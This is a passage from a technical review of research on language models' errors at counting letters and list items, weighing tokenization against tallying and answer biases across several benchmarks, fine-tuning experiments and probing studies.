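Practice on a letter almost eliminated errors on that letter. The test words were new, so the model had not simply memorized the answers, but new words can contain familiar tokens. A model that learns from "blueberry" that the token "berry" has two r's can use that in "strawberry". Conde and colleagues think the model learned the number of r's in each token this way. If so, fine-tuning improved access to letters in a very narrow form, without teaching the model to spell or to add.

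The results for m don't fit that explanation. Knowing how many r's each token has doesn't help a model count m's, yet fine-tuning on r cut the errors on m from 917 to 125. Conde and colleagues conclude that the model learned, to some extent, to count letters in general, as a person would.

The results for the letter "a" are evidence against that conclusion, because a model that had learned to count letters would be able to count a's. Fine-tuning on "r" reduced the errors on "a" only from 1,011 to 983, a difference that could be chance, and fine-tuning on "m" didn't reduce them at all.

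One possible explanation is that the fine-tuning changed which answers the model favoured. Most English words have no m or just one, so a model that stopped overcounting could improve a great deal on m without getting better at adding. Words with more than one a are much more common. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't give the score of a program that always answers zero or break the errors down by the correct count. The letter a may also be harder to count in itself, as it seemed to be for GPT-4o mini even when every letter was visible.

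After fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples, GPT-4o counted r's correctly in more than 99% of new words. It is therefore unlikely that the model had been fundamentally unable to add up two or three r's. Its earlier errors more likely came from poor access to the letters or a poor choice of answer.

Further tests on the fine-tuned GPT-4o could distinguish between these explanations. If the model learned how many r's each token contains, it should do worse on words made from tokens that never appeared in its practice words. If it learned to spell, it should also spell better than it did before fine-tuning. If it learned to tally, it should improve at counting whole words in a list, where spelling doesn't help.

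### The public record

Most people know about letter counting from chatbots rather than experiments. Examples of chatbots miscounting the letters in "strawberry" spread widely in 2024 and prompted Xu and Ma's study, among others. Conde and colleagues mention that OpenAI apparently called o1 "strawberry" internally before its release.

A correct answer to such a famous question is weak evidence of any ability. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had explicitly trained recent models on the question. Its examples of failures from two months earlier include questions about misspelled and made-up words, which a model is unlikely to have stored answers for. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could answer the famous question, and users soon reported that it failed on "cranberry".

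Like "strawberry", "cranberry" has three r's and ends in "berry", so a fix that works for only one of the two words looks like a memorized answer. But a model with a real, slightly unreliable counting ability would lead to the same reports. If a chatbot counted correctly in 99% of words and users tried 1,000 different ones, about ten would fail, and people would post those ten. The failures in *Spelling Bee Embeddings* were also selected from attempts to trip the models up, although the paper notes that they were not hard to find.

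A single failure disproves the claim that a model always counts correctly, but it can't show how often the model fails or which step went wrong. Often it isn't clear what the user tested, because the same chatbot may answer with or without reasoning. GPT-5.4's success on the invented word "waspbewwy", for example, depended entirely on whether reasoning was turned on, so two people could truthfully report opposite results for the same model.

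Correct answers are just as hard to interpret. A company can get a model to answer correctly by training it on the question, improving its knowledge of spelling, having it write the letters out, or passing the question to a program. A user who sees only "three" can't tell which method the company used.

To test an announced fix convincingly, researchers would ask repeatedly about many words that nobody has discussed online, and record whether the model reasoned, spelled the word out or ran code. The six-model experiment that included "waspbewwy" came fairly close, but its five questions are far too few to estimate how often these models fail on words in general.

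## Error patterns across thousands of words

Researchers can also look for the cause of counting errors without changing the text, the tokens or the model. They ask the model the same question about thousands of words and check which properties of the words and their tokens predict wrong answers. Errors should depend on how a word splits into tokens if the model lacks access to the letters inside them, and on how much there is to count if it counts poorly.

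Comparing errors across thousands of words avoids the unusual input that separators and forced splits create, which is why Uzan and Pinter prefer it to inserting characters. But words differ in many ways at once. A long word usually has more tokens and more repeated letters than a short one and is usually rarer, so any of these properties can predict errors without causing them.

Splitting a word into tokens does not by itself rule out exact counting. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens, so a model that has learned the right number for each token can count correctly without seeing any letters. Only experiments can show which properties lead to errors.

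### Repeated letters

Fu and colleagues drew 10,000 words at random from a public list of about a third of a million. They asked eight models to tabulate how often each letter occurs in each word. GPT-4o did best but still got 17% of the words wrong. Most of the models failed on more than half of the words, and the four with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63% to 74%.

The researchers then correlated the errors with six properties of the words. A correlation of zero means no consistent relationship, and a positive one here means more errors on words with more of the property.

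| Property of the word | Lowest of eight models | Highest | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Average frequency of its tokens | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Repeated letters across different tokens | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Repeated letters | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

"Repeated letters" is the number of letters minus the number of distinct letters, which is two for "strawberry".

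Word frequency made almost no difference, although one would expect models to know the spelling of common words better. Models did make slightly fewer errors on words made of common tokens, as expected. Fu and colleagues treat this effect as negligible, but a correlation of −0.15 across 10,000 words is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Repeated letters predicted errors best in every model, while the number of tokens was a much weaker predictor. The researchers concluded that the fundamental problem is counting itself rather than tokenization.

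The all-or-nothing scoring explains part of the effect of length, because longer words usually have more distinct letters and so more entries to get right. It can't explain the effect of repeated letters, because among words of the same length, those with more repeats have fewer entries.

A model can fail on repeated letters without adding anything up. If it enters a 1 for every letter it detects, it will be right about every word without repeats and wrong about every word with them. Fu and colleagues raise the possibility that models have learned to favour answers of 0 or 1, because most letters occur at most once in a word. When a letter occurred two or three times, most wrong answers were indeed too low.

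They also tested the effect of tokenization more directly by looking only at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. The error rates were similar whether both copies were in one token, as with the r's in "berry", or in two. Since the models rarely missed a letter that occurred once, the researchers attributed the errors on letters in two tokens to mistakes in adding.

This comparison is good because it holds the true count at two, but similar error rates can have different causes. When both copies of the letter are in one token, the model needs access to the number of copies in that token, whereas it has to add one and one when they are in different tokens. A tendency to answer "one" would also produce similar error rates in both cases. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that a letter pair inside a single token is especially hard to detect, but it doesn't show that tallying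 causes the errors.

The models also rarely listed letters that were absent from a word, which shows that they can usually identify which letters are present. To count letters, however, a model also needs information about how many copies of a letter each token holds, and it could have learned that "berry" contains an r without learning that it contains two. Fu and colleagues take the result as proof that the models can detect letters and only fail to count them, but the models may instead lack this information about repeated letters.

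Common letters produced more errors than rare ones in seven of the eight models. The researchers attribute this to common letters being repeated more often. That is probably part of the reason, but Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in strings where rare and common letters occurred about equally often.

### Four tasks and seven models

Uzan and Pinter built CharBench to study tokenization on a larger scale. They took strings of 4 to 10 characters from a broad collection of text, with balanced numbers of each length. The first version of their paper reports over 10,000 words and the published version 175,000 strings, but both give the same scores. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, two large Llama models and Mistral 7B. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not spell the word out first.

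This table gives the average score in percent and the average correlation between correct answers and each property. The signs are reversed from the previous table, so a negative correlation here means that errors increase with the property.

| Task | Score | Number of tokens | Characters per token | Word length | True answer | Length of the letter's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of a letter | 77.3 | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.31 | – |
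| Distinct letters | 48.0 | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.23 | – |
| Position of first occurrence | 43.6 | 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.23 |
| Position of last occurrence | 32.4 | −0.04 | −0.13 | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.15 |

When models count how often a letter occurs in a word, the true count predicts their errors best and the number of tokens hardly predicts them at all. Uzan and Pinter conclude that tokenization plays only a small part in counting and a larger part in locating letters.

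All of these correlations are weak. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship explains, so even −0.31 explains less than 10%. The correlations are also averages, and they vary between models. For Llama 3.3 70B, correctness had almost no correlation with the true count (−0.01) but a correlation of −0.36 with word length.

The effect of the true count is weak evidence about tallying, for the same reason as the effect of repeated letters. A program that always answers "1" does no tallying, but its accuracy still depends on the true count because it is right only when that count is 1. The models in CharBench also tended to undercount on this task, as they would if they favoured low answers.

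A habit of answering "1" may also explain why letter occurrence was the easiest task. The right answer is probably "1" for most of these short strings, as it was for at least 78% of Xu and Ma's questions, so an average score of 77.3% might require little skill. Uzan and Pinter instead suspect that developers used later training to fix models' answers to this famous question, and the fine-tuning experiment with GPT-4o shows that such training can work.

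On the distinct-letters task, three of the models similarly did much better when a larger share of the word's letters were distinct, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.67. A model that answered with the word's length would produce this pattern, since it would be right only when no letter repeats.

Uzan and Pinter also checked whether different models fail on the same questions. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The overlap was negligible for letter occurrence and substantial for the position of the last occurrence. Most of this difference could come from the error rates, so it may not mean that only the second task has words that are hard for every model. Two models with unrelated errors would overlap by about 13% at the average error rate for letter occurrence and by about 51% at the average error rate for last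 position.

### Why locating a letter needs more access than counting it

A position depends on the lengths of all the earlier tokens and on the order of the letters in the target token:

$$\text{position} = \sum_{i<t} \text{length}(\text{token}_i) + \text{offset in token}_t$$

where t is the token that contains the letter. To find the last r in "strawberry", counting from 0, a model needs the lengths of "str" and "aw", which add up to five. It also needs to know that the last r in "berry" is three places after the b, which makes the answer eight.

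The order of a word's letters does not change how many r's it has. The five letters of "berry" can be arranged in 60 orders, all with two r's.

The length of the token that holds the letter should matter more for this task, because a longer token has more possible offsets. Hiraoka and Inui's finding that models spell the later letters of a token less accurately is consistent with this. In CharBench, the correlation for this length was −0.23 on the first-occurrence task, weaker than the −0.31 for the letter's true position. For GPT-4o, however, token length was the best predictor on both position tasks, at −0.25 and −0.26.

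Longer words tend to contain longer tokens, so word length could explain this result. For GPT-4o, it can't explain all of it, at least if the effects are roughly linear. Word length had a correlation of only −0.14 with GPT-4o's accuracy on first position, and it can't produce a correlation with accuracy stronger than its own.

Locating a letter also requires more counting, because the model has to count everything before it. The low scores on the position tasks therefore don't directly measure poor access to letters.

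Guessing also affected the results for the last occurrence. GPT-3.5 did much better on letters near the end of the word, with a correlation of 0.47 between accuracy and relative position. The models tended to give positions that were too high on this task, which helps when the letter is near the end.

The number of tokens in a word had an average correlation of 0.00 with accuracy on first position, although the length of the token containing the letter clearly mattered. The number of tokens could also miss an effect of tokenization on counting. Uzan and Pinter measured the length of the relevant token only for the position tasks, so their contrast between counting and locating depends partly on having a better measure for locating.

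### Random strings of the same length

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *SyntaxBench* by comparing English words with random strings. For each word, they generated a string of the same length from the letters a to z. Tokenizers split these strings into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters compared with 3.2 for the English words.

The study covered eight open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on six tasks, with zero, one or four worked examples and, for some models, with reasoning on and off. Of 197 comparisons between English and random input, 25 showed a statistically significant difference after a strict correction for the number of tests, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those.

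One of the tasks, which the benchmark calls "count_chars", asks for the length of the string, not for the occurrences of a letter. Another asks whether a letter is in the string at all. These are five models' scores with four examples and reasoning off, in percent:

| Model | Length, English | Length, random | Contains letter, English | Contains letter, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 75.5 | 64.0 | 77.5 | 88.0 |
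| Qwen3.5 9B | 79.0 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.5 | 100 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 96.5 | 99.5 | 96.8 | 99.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 |

Comparing English words with random strings of the same lengths gives better evidence about tokenization than a correlation across ordinary words, because both sets have the same true answers on the length task. Familiarity should favour the English words, yet four of the five models were more accurate on the random strings, Qwen3.5 9B by 18 points.

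All five models did better on random strings in the containment task, which requires no counting, although the larger models had little room to improve. Smaller tokens therefore seem to help models access letters. The smallest model found letters more reliably in random strings than in English words, but was worse at giving the strings' lengths. It may have remembered the lengths of familiar words, or been too weak at adding to benefit from smaller tokens.

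Larni and colleagues then grouped the strings by number of tokens. With reasoning off and no worked examples, accuracy at giving the length of English words fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning on, it fell from 100% to 75%. They interpret these drops as further evidence that tokens hide letters from the model.

By itself, the drop suggests the reverse. The models got 43 of 44 single-token words right, even though each of these words hides all its letters in one token. If hidden letters were the main obstacle, these words should have been among the hardest. The random strings had more tokens than English words of the same length and were easier.

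These results are consistent once length is taken into account. Only fairly short, common strings, such as "getter" and "terminal", become single tokens, while English words with six or more tokens are mostly long and rare. The drop from 97.7% to 46.2% therefore combines the effects of more tokens, a larger answer and a less familiar word. In the comparison with random strings, which holds length fixed, more tokens go with better scores.

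Scores were also higher on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens, which Larni and colleagues offer as support for their explanation. But the random strings in each group are shorter, and shorter strings are easier. At the average token lengths, three tokens hold about nine or ten letters of English but only five or six letters of a random string.

The individual errors reported are also weak evidence. Gemma 4 gave the length of "undeclared" as 11 instead of 10, and that of "osphresiology" as 14 instead of 13. Both words consist of tokens with several letters, but so do most long English words, including those the model got right. A stricter test would compare English words and random strings with the same length and number of tokens. If random strings are easier only because they are split into smaller tokens, the gap should disappear.

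The benchmark's hardest task asks for the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS 20B, got 6.75% right with four examples, and no other model got more than 0.5%. Finding a character position means adding up the lengths of hundreds of tokens. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each token's length right and never made a mistake in adding, it would still find a position 250 tokens into a document only about 8% of the time. Mistakes in adding could produce an equally low score, so the score doesn't show whether a model failed at token lengths or at addition.

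### Separating length, count and token split

A correlation with one property can even point in the wrong direction. Suppose that splitting words more finely makes counting easier at every length, but that long words usually have more tokens:

| Hypothetical words | Accuracy with few tokens | Accuracy with many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Short words | 90% of 80 words | 94% of 20 words |
| Long words | 60% of 20 words | 70% of 80 words |
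| All words | 84% | 75% |

Having more tokens improves accuracy in both groups, but appears to lower it by nine points across all words because most words with many tokens are long.

A *partial correlation* removes the effect of one property before measuring that of another. For the number of tokens with word length held constant, it is

$$r_{T \mid L} = \frac{r_T - r_L\, r_{TL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_L^2)(1-r_{TL}^2)}}$$

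where $r_T$ and $r_L$ are the correlations of accuracy with the number of tokens and with length, and $r_{TL}$ is the correlation between the two properties.

In CharBench, the averages for letter occurrence are $r_T$ = −0.048 and $r_L$ = −0.209. If the correlation between length and number of tokens is above 0.23, which is likely, the partial correlation becomes positive. At 0.5, it is about 0.07. Words of the same length would then be slightly easier when the tokenizer splits them into more tokens, despite the weak negative $r_T$. The same calculation reverses the sign for every model in Fu and colleagues' study if the correlation between length and number of tokens is above 0.51.

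This calculation from published averages shows that the near-zero correlations with the number of tokens are compatible with an effect in either direction. It doesn't show that finer splits help, and even a partial correlation of 0.07 would be small.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to a different task, producing words that meet spelling constraints. Across 2,007 words, the partial correlation with success was −0.446 for length and −0.110 for the number of tokens, so length mattered more. The researchers also repeated the comparison among words of the same length, which avoids assuming a linear relationship between length and success. The result does not carry over directly to letter counting, because the researchers were concerned that models need more steps to write words with more tokens, whereas in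 a counting question the word is part of the input.

For letter counting, a logistic regression could include all the properties at once:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{length} + \beta_2\,\text{count} + \beta_3\,\text{tokens} + \beta_4\,\text{frequency}$$

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. The coefficient $\beta_3$ measures how p changes with the number of tokens among words with the same length, true count and frequency. It should be positive if hidden letters are the main problem, because splitting a word more finely hides fewer of its letters, and negative if the main problem is adding counts across tokens.

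Both problems could exist and cancel each other out, so the regression should also include the length of the tokens that contain the target letter and whether two copies of the letter share a token. It should treat counts of one, two and three as separate categories, because a model biased towards answering "1" will be far more accurate when the correct count is one than when it is two. Characters per token adds little, since it is word length divided by the number of tokens.

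Researchers can also balance the words before running the test. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) uses words of six to nine letters with counts of one, two and three, and has 66 questions for each of the 12 combinations of length and count. Every word has exactly two repeated letters by Fu and colleagues' definition, so the answer cannot be inferred from a word's length or its amount of repetition.

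That last condition was essential. In an earlier design that balanced only length, a predictor given only the amount of repetition got the count right 59.4% of the time. In the final design, it got 27.1%, no better than always giving the same answer. A predictor given the letters each word contained still got 40.4%, so some clues remained. The design also doesn't balance how the words split into tokens, which a test of tokenization would need to do.

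Researchers can also hold the word constant by comparing models with different tokenizers. If one tokenizer splits a word into two pieces and another splits it into four, the word's length, count and frequency are the same for both models. To allow for differences in general skill, researchers can compare each model's result on the word with that model's average. If hidden letters matter, each model should do unusually badly on the words its tokenizer splits most coarsely. CharBench includes models from four companies, so its data could support this comparison.

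### Practical tasks that depend on characters

Letter counting has little practical use, but other tasks also require knowledge of individual characters. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, collected ten of them in four groups:

- transforming sequences, such as encoding a message in Morse code or writing the complement of a DNA strand
- cleaning up text, such as repairing misread characters or masking part of a phone number
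- handling structured data, such as aligned tables and tree diagrams
- reading two-dimensional patterns, such as game maps and boards

The tasks are meant to keep the reasoning simple so that failures reflect trouble with characters. The DNA task, for instance, supplies the pairing rules and requires no knowledge of biology. In the map tasks, each character stands for an object, and a tokenizer may merge an object with its neighbours or with the spaces beside it. A model then has to work out what each token contains before it can locate anything.

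These are some of the scores, in percent. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model and DeepSeek-V3 is not. The o4-mini columns show an OpenAI reasoning model at its low and high settings.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn text into a log of keystrokes | 86 | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| Recover text from a log of keystrokes | 0 | 94 | 95 | 98 |
| Read a map from the game FrozenLake | 93 | 99 | 79 | 87 |
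| Find diagonal lines of five on a Gomoku board | 30 | 81 | 42 | 97 |
| Find differences between two character pictures (F1) | 7 | 97 | 58 | 95 |

(F1 combines how many of the differences a model found with how many of its reported differences were real.)

Reasoning helped a great deal on several tasks. Hou and colleagues found that the reasoning models wrote out the characters of each token in their working, as other models do when they spell a word before counting. But the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 2,100 tokens on an average keystroke question, compared with 21 for DeepSeek-V3.

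The benchmark is meant to isolate access to characters, but some of its tasks also require other skills. DeepSeek-V3 could turn text into keystrokes 86% of the time, which requires spelling, but it never recovered the text from a keystroke log. Recovering the text requires applying each keystroke in turn, including backspaces, and remembering the result, so the failure may come from difficulty keeping track of the changing text. Finding a diagonal on a game board similarly requires comparing several rows, even if the model can identify every piece.

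A version of each task with every character in its own token would help separate these demands. If DeepSeek-V3 still missed the diagonals on such a board, characters hidden inside tokens could not be the main reason. The researchers list counting characters among the abilities for the tables, maps and boards, but the benchmark does not score it separately.

More reasoning did not help every model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output mostly did worse than an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Hou and colleagues controlled how long it reasoned on the DNA, RNA and protein tasks by cutting the reasoning off at a limit or adding a word such as "Wait" when the model was about to stop early. Its results improved as the reasoning grew to about 500 tokens, levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000, and then declined.

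This curve measures how similar the model's answers were to the correct ones, not how often they were correct. The same model got none of these questions exactly right in the main test, so the curve mostly shows how wrong its answers were. It is weak evidence of how reasoning affects a model that can do the task.

The researchers also trained a probe at each layer of Qwen2.5 7B to estimate how often each character occurs in a string, using only the model's internal state at the string's last token. Baseline probes trained on shuffled answers had an F1 score of about 0.16. The real probes scored much higher, and their scores rose sharply in the first two or three layers, so the model quickly combines information about the characters in earlier tokens.

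The probe's scores were highest for normal words and special symbols, lower for misspelled words and lowest for random letters. In SyntaxBench, by contrast, random strings were usually easier than words. The two results may be compatible, because the probe could use only the last token's state, and a low score there doesn't mean that the model lacks access to the letters. A random string has more tokens for its length, and information about its letters may stay at the earlier ones, where attention can still reach it when the model answers a question.

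## Counting whole words in lists, matched to letter tasks

Separators, forced splits and changed training make letters easier for a model to access. Another control instead replaces the letters with visible items, such as whole words in a list, so the model still has to count but doesn't need to look inside tokens. If it miscounts those items too, hidden letters cannot explain those errors.

### One count, three questions

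A matched set of questions asks for the same count in three forms:

| Version | Input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Intact word | strawberry | How many r's? |
| Spelled-out word | s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y | How many r's? |
| Word list | sun, tree, river, apple, wall, bread, egg, river, river, yard | How many times does "river" occur? |

The right answer is always three. The word list replaces each letter of "strawberry" with a word, using the same word whenever a letter repeats. It has ten items but only eight different words, and "river" appears third, eighth and ninth, where "strawberry" has its r's.

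Suppose a model answers 72% of intact-word questions correctly, 90% of spelled-out questions and 90% of word-list questions. The 18-point difference between intact and spelled-out words estimates how much accuracy the model loses because tokens hide the letters. The word-list questions involve no letters, so that score estimates how often the model both tallies and reports correctly. If overall accuracy is the product of the success rates at each step, the model's probability of accessing the letters correctly is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80.

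The ratio of the two scores is more informative than the difference. A model with the same access to letters that counted half as well would score 36% on letters and 45% on words, so hidden letters would seem to lower its score by only nine points.

The spelled-out and word-list scores may also differ from each other. GPT-4o mini, for instance, counted common letters less accurately than rare ones even when every letter was visible. A gap between the two scores means the model handles visible letters and visible words differently, so neither score measures tallying alone.

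The comparison works only if the questions are alike in other respects:

- Length: a ten-letter word needs a ten-item list, because a longer list gives the model more chances to lose its place.
- True count: large counts are harder than small ones, and some models favour the answer "1".
- Answer format: every version should demand a number alone, so that the model can't spell the word out first.
- Repetition: different words act as landmarks in a list, while identical neighbours are easy to skip or count twice.
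- Distractors: counting the r's in "strawberry" means ignoring seven other letters, so the list needs seven other words.

Most list benchmarks don't meet the last condition, because they ask for the total number of items and so give the model nothing to ignore. They are comparable to letter tasks that ask for a word's length rather than its number of r's.

### Early comparisons of letters and words

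Shin and Kaneko (2024), in *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words*, paired several character tasks with word tasks. They took their text from Wikipedia and used 100 prompts per task. These are the counting scores, in percent:

| Task | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini 1.5 | Mistral 7B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting characters | 59 | 51 | 63 | 60 | 98 |
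| Counting words | 98 | 93 | 97 | 91 | 100 |

The models scored 31 to 42 points lower on counting characters than on counting words, far more than chance could produce with 100 prompts. But the two tasks differ too much for access to letters to explain the whole gap. Some character questions asked about a category, such as the number of vowels in "supercalifragilistic", which requires sorting the letters into vowels and consonants and then counting to eight. Shin and Kaneko also don't report whether the word questions were similar to the character questions in length or correct count.

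Their Korean results contain a closer comparison. A written Korean character is a block of several letters, so a model can receive a whole character as one unit without direct access to its letters. GPT-4 counted characters correctly 49% of the time and letters 27% of the time, and the other two models they tested in Korean were each 23 percentage points less accurate on letters. But there are more letters than characters to go through, and the models often failed to give a usable answer about letters.

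In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 count letters and words in lists of 1 to 100 items, with 30 lists of each length. The two tasks are not cleanly matched, because each letter list repeated a single letter, while the words in a word list were all different and one to three tokens long. Any difference between the scores could therefore arise because identical items are harder to keep track of, rather than because they are letters.

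Their main finding is that both models counted more accurately when the right answer was a number that people write often. GPT-4 correctly answered 30 for a list of 30 letters, but also answered 30 for a list of 29. For word lists, GPT-4's accuracy had an absolute rank correlation of 0.84 with the number's frequency in web text and 0.70 with the number's size.

Small numbers tend to be common, so the researchers also compared numbers of about the same size. They picked twelve numbers, including 30, 45 and 100, that are at least twice as frequent as each of the two numbers on either side. Accuracy was much higher on these twelve than on their neighbours.

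McCoy and his co-authors explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{list}) \propto P(\text{list} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

If a model's estimate of the list's length fits 29 twice as well as 30, but 30 is five times as common a number, the odds favor 30 by five to two. Common numbers have this advantage only when the model's count is uncertain, because an exact tally would fit only one answer.

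How common the *items* were mattered much less. The researchers compared lists of common and rare words that were split into tokens in the same way. GPT-4 did slightly better on the common words and GPT-3.5 on the rare ones.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), extends the word-list test to five models. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, and a number's frequency predicted accuracy better than its size did in every model but Llama 3. A follow-up on the reasoning model o1, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), found that it still favoured probable answers on other tasks. The model decoded a simple cipher correctly 92% of the time when the hidden message was likely text and 47% when it was very unlikely. The follow-up did not test counting, so it is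 unclear whether o1 still favours common numbers when counting.

All these models are several generations old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. But a much more detailed study of list counting also found a bias toward certain numbers.

### Ten words but not eleven

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open chat models on the same 1,300 questions. Each question contained a list of 3 to 15 items separated by spaces, and the model had to reply with a single whole number. There were 20 lists of each length for each of five kinds of item: common English words, rare English words, words from one foreign language, words from several languages, and random strings such as "7nyh5".

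The study appeared in 2026, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025. These are some of the results, in percent. The fourth column is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, with all five kinds of item combined.

| Model | Common words | Random strings | Even minus odd | Wrong answers that were too low (common words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86 | 93 | +10 | 11 |
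| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70 | 92 | +40 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58 | 77 | +36 | 75 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45 | 70 | +39 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 54 | −24 | 99 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38 | 46 | +24 | 94 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30 | 45 | +5 | 95 |

Six of the seven models miscounted at least 30% of the common-word lists, even though no question required them to know any letters. Models can therefore miscount items that are visible to them, even in lists of 15 or fewer.

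Qwen 32B has the strangest pattern. These are its scores by length, in percent, together with those of a probe that Ait Hou and colleagues trained to read the count from its internal activations:

| Number of items | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, common words | 100 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 85 | 0 |
| Model, random strings | 100 | 55 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Probe, common words | 93 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 88 | 93 |

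The model counted all 20 lists of ten common words correctly but only one of the 20 lists of eleven. It usually answered 12 for eleven words and tended to answer 14 for fifteen. It did much better on twelve words than on eleven, so increasing list length alone does not explain its errors.

The result of a matched design can depend heavily on the length tested. A tester who paired ten-letter words with lists of ten common words would conclude that Qwen 32B counts perfectly, and that all its mistakes about word length come from letters being hidden inside tokens. With eleven-letter words and eleven-item lists, the same tester would conclude that the model can hardly count at all. Testers therefore need to compare a range of lengths and report the scores for each length separately.

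The other models made different kinds of errors. Llama 70B's wrong answers were almost always too low, and OLMo's clustered on a few mid-sized numbers. Models from the same family didn't always share an error pattern. Gemma 9B lacked Gemma 27B's bias toward even numbers and gave the same mid-sized number for longer lists, which made it accidentally right on some odd lengths.

Part of Qwen's bias toward even lengths was present before instruction tuning. On common words, the base version of Qwen 32B scored 47 points higher on even lengths than on odd ones, and the instruction-tuned version scored 77 points higher. The cause is unknown. McCoy's finding makes number frequency a possible cause, but the frequency of numbers in a sample of OLMo's training documents did not predict which lists of eight or more items OLMo would get right.

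### More tokens per item

Every model in the study counted random strings better than common words, by 7 to 24 points, although the random strings took about four times as many tokens per item. In one pair of eleven-item examples, the common words took 11 tokens and the random strings took 49.

Accuracy did not simply rise with the number of tokens either. An eleven-item list took 31 tokens when the words were rare and 21 when they came from mixed languages. Averaged over all lengths, Qwen 32B counted 75% of the rare-word lists correctly but only 45% of the mixed-language lists, its worst result. Llama 70B, however, did better on mixed-language lists than on lists of common English words.

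These results contradict the idea that a model has more trouble counting an item when the tokenizer breaks it into pieces. They are not evidence about the effect of hidden letters, because the task was to count whole items. Smaller tokens should help with letter counting because they hide less, but the model doesn't need that information here, so the advantage of random strings requires another explanation.

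Ait Hou and colleagues point out that the random items are also more distinctive. A string like "7nyh5" resembles nothing else in its list, which may make the items easier to tell apart. Another possibility is that a model merges adjacent common words. One of the study's examples contains "rock fire road forest", with only spaces between the items, and a model could count "fire road" as one item. More tokens may also give a model more room for computation, which may have helped Llama do better on single-letter tokens.

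One way to separate these explanations is to vary the number of tokens per item while keeping the kind of item the same, for example by comparing equally common words of one, two and three tokens. Adding commas would show whether unclear boundaries were part of the problem.

The researchers tested whether the model counts the chunks of text between spaces. They gave Qwen 32B lists in which one item was a two-word phrase such as "new york", so a list of ten items had eleven chunks. On lists with an even number of items, the model gave the number of items 65–78% of the time and the number of chunks at most 12.5% of the time. On lists of eleven items, it answered 12 85% of the time. They concluded that it was not counting chunks.

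The test can't support that conclusion, because the two counts always differ by one, so one of them is even. The even count is the number of items in a ten-item list and the number of chunks in an eleven-item list. The model's preference for even numbers could therefore produce both results whether it counts items or chunks. Lists with *two* two-word phrases would avoid this, since the counts would be both even or both odd.

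### A readable count and a wrong answer

A model that answers wrongly may never have formed the right count, or may have formed it and reported a different number. To investigate, Ait Hou and colleagues recorded each model's internal state just before it answered, for 520 lists of common words. They then trained a linear probe to predict the true count from that state, and tested the probe on lists it had not seen.

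The probes were right for 92–98% of the lists, while the models were right for 30–89%. On the lists that a model got wrong, its probe predicted the true count 85–96% of the time. A probe trained on shuffled labels was right about 7% of the time. Probes trained to predict the model's wrong answer were less accurate, at 40–76% on the same lists.

Qwen 32B's errors on lists of eleven words look like failures to report the count, as Datta and colleagues found for letter counts. The probe read 11 from most of these lists, but when the researchers forced the answer to start with the digit 1, the model gave 2 a probability of 0.89 as the next digit and 1 a probability of 0.11.

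However, the probe could have scored well by detecting the length of the prompt rather than a count of items. Most of the common words are single tokens, so adding one to a list usually makes the prompt one token longer. The main scores all come from common-word lists, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. The probe also failed on lists longer than the 3 to 10 items it was trained on, predicting about 10 for all of them and never getting the count right.

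The models' written answers are better evidence that they could count the items. When the researchers told them to enumerate the items before giving a total, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B got 98–100% of lists of 10 to 15 common words right, OLMo got at least 97%, and the even-number bias disappeared. The models must have identified the items correctly to do this. But enumeration also makes tallying easier, so these results don't show that the models had the right total when they answered directly.

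Reasoning in general was not enough to remove the bias. R1-Distill wrote out its reasoning before every answer and still had the same bias as the ordinary Qwen model it resembles. Rewording the question also made little difference.

### A repair that did not transfer

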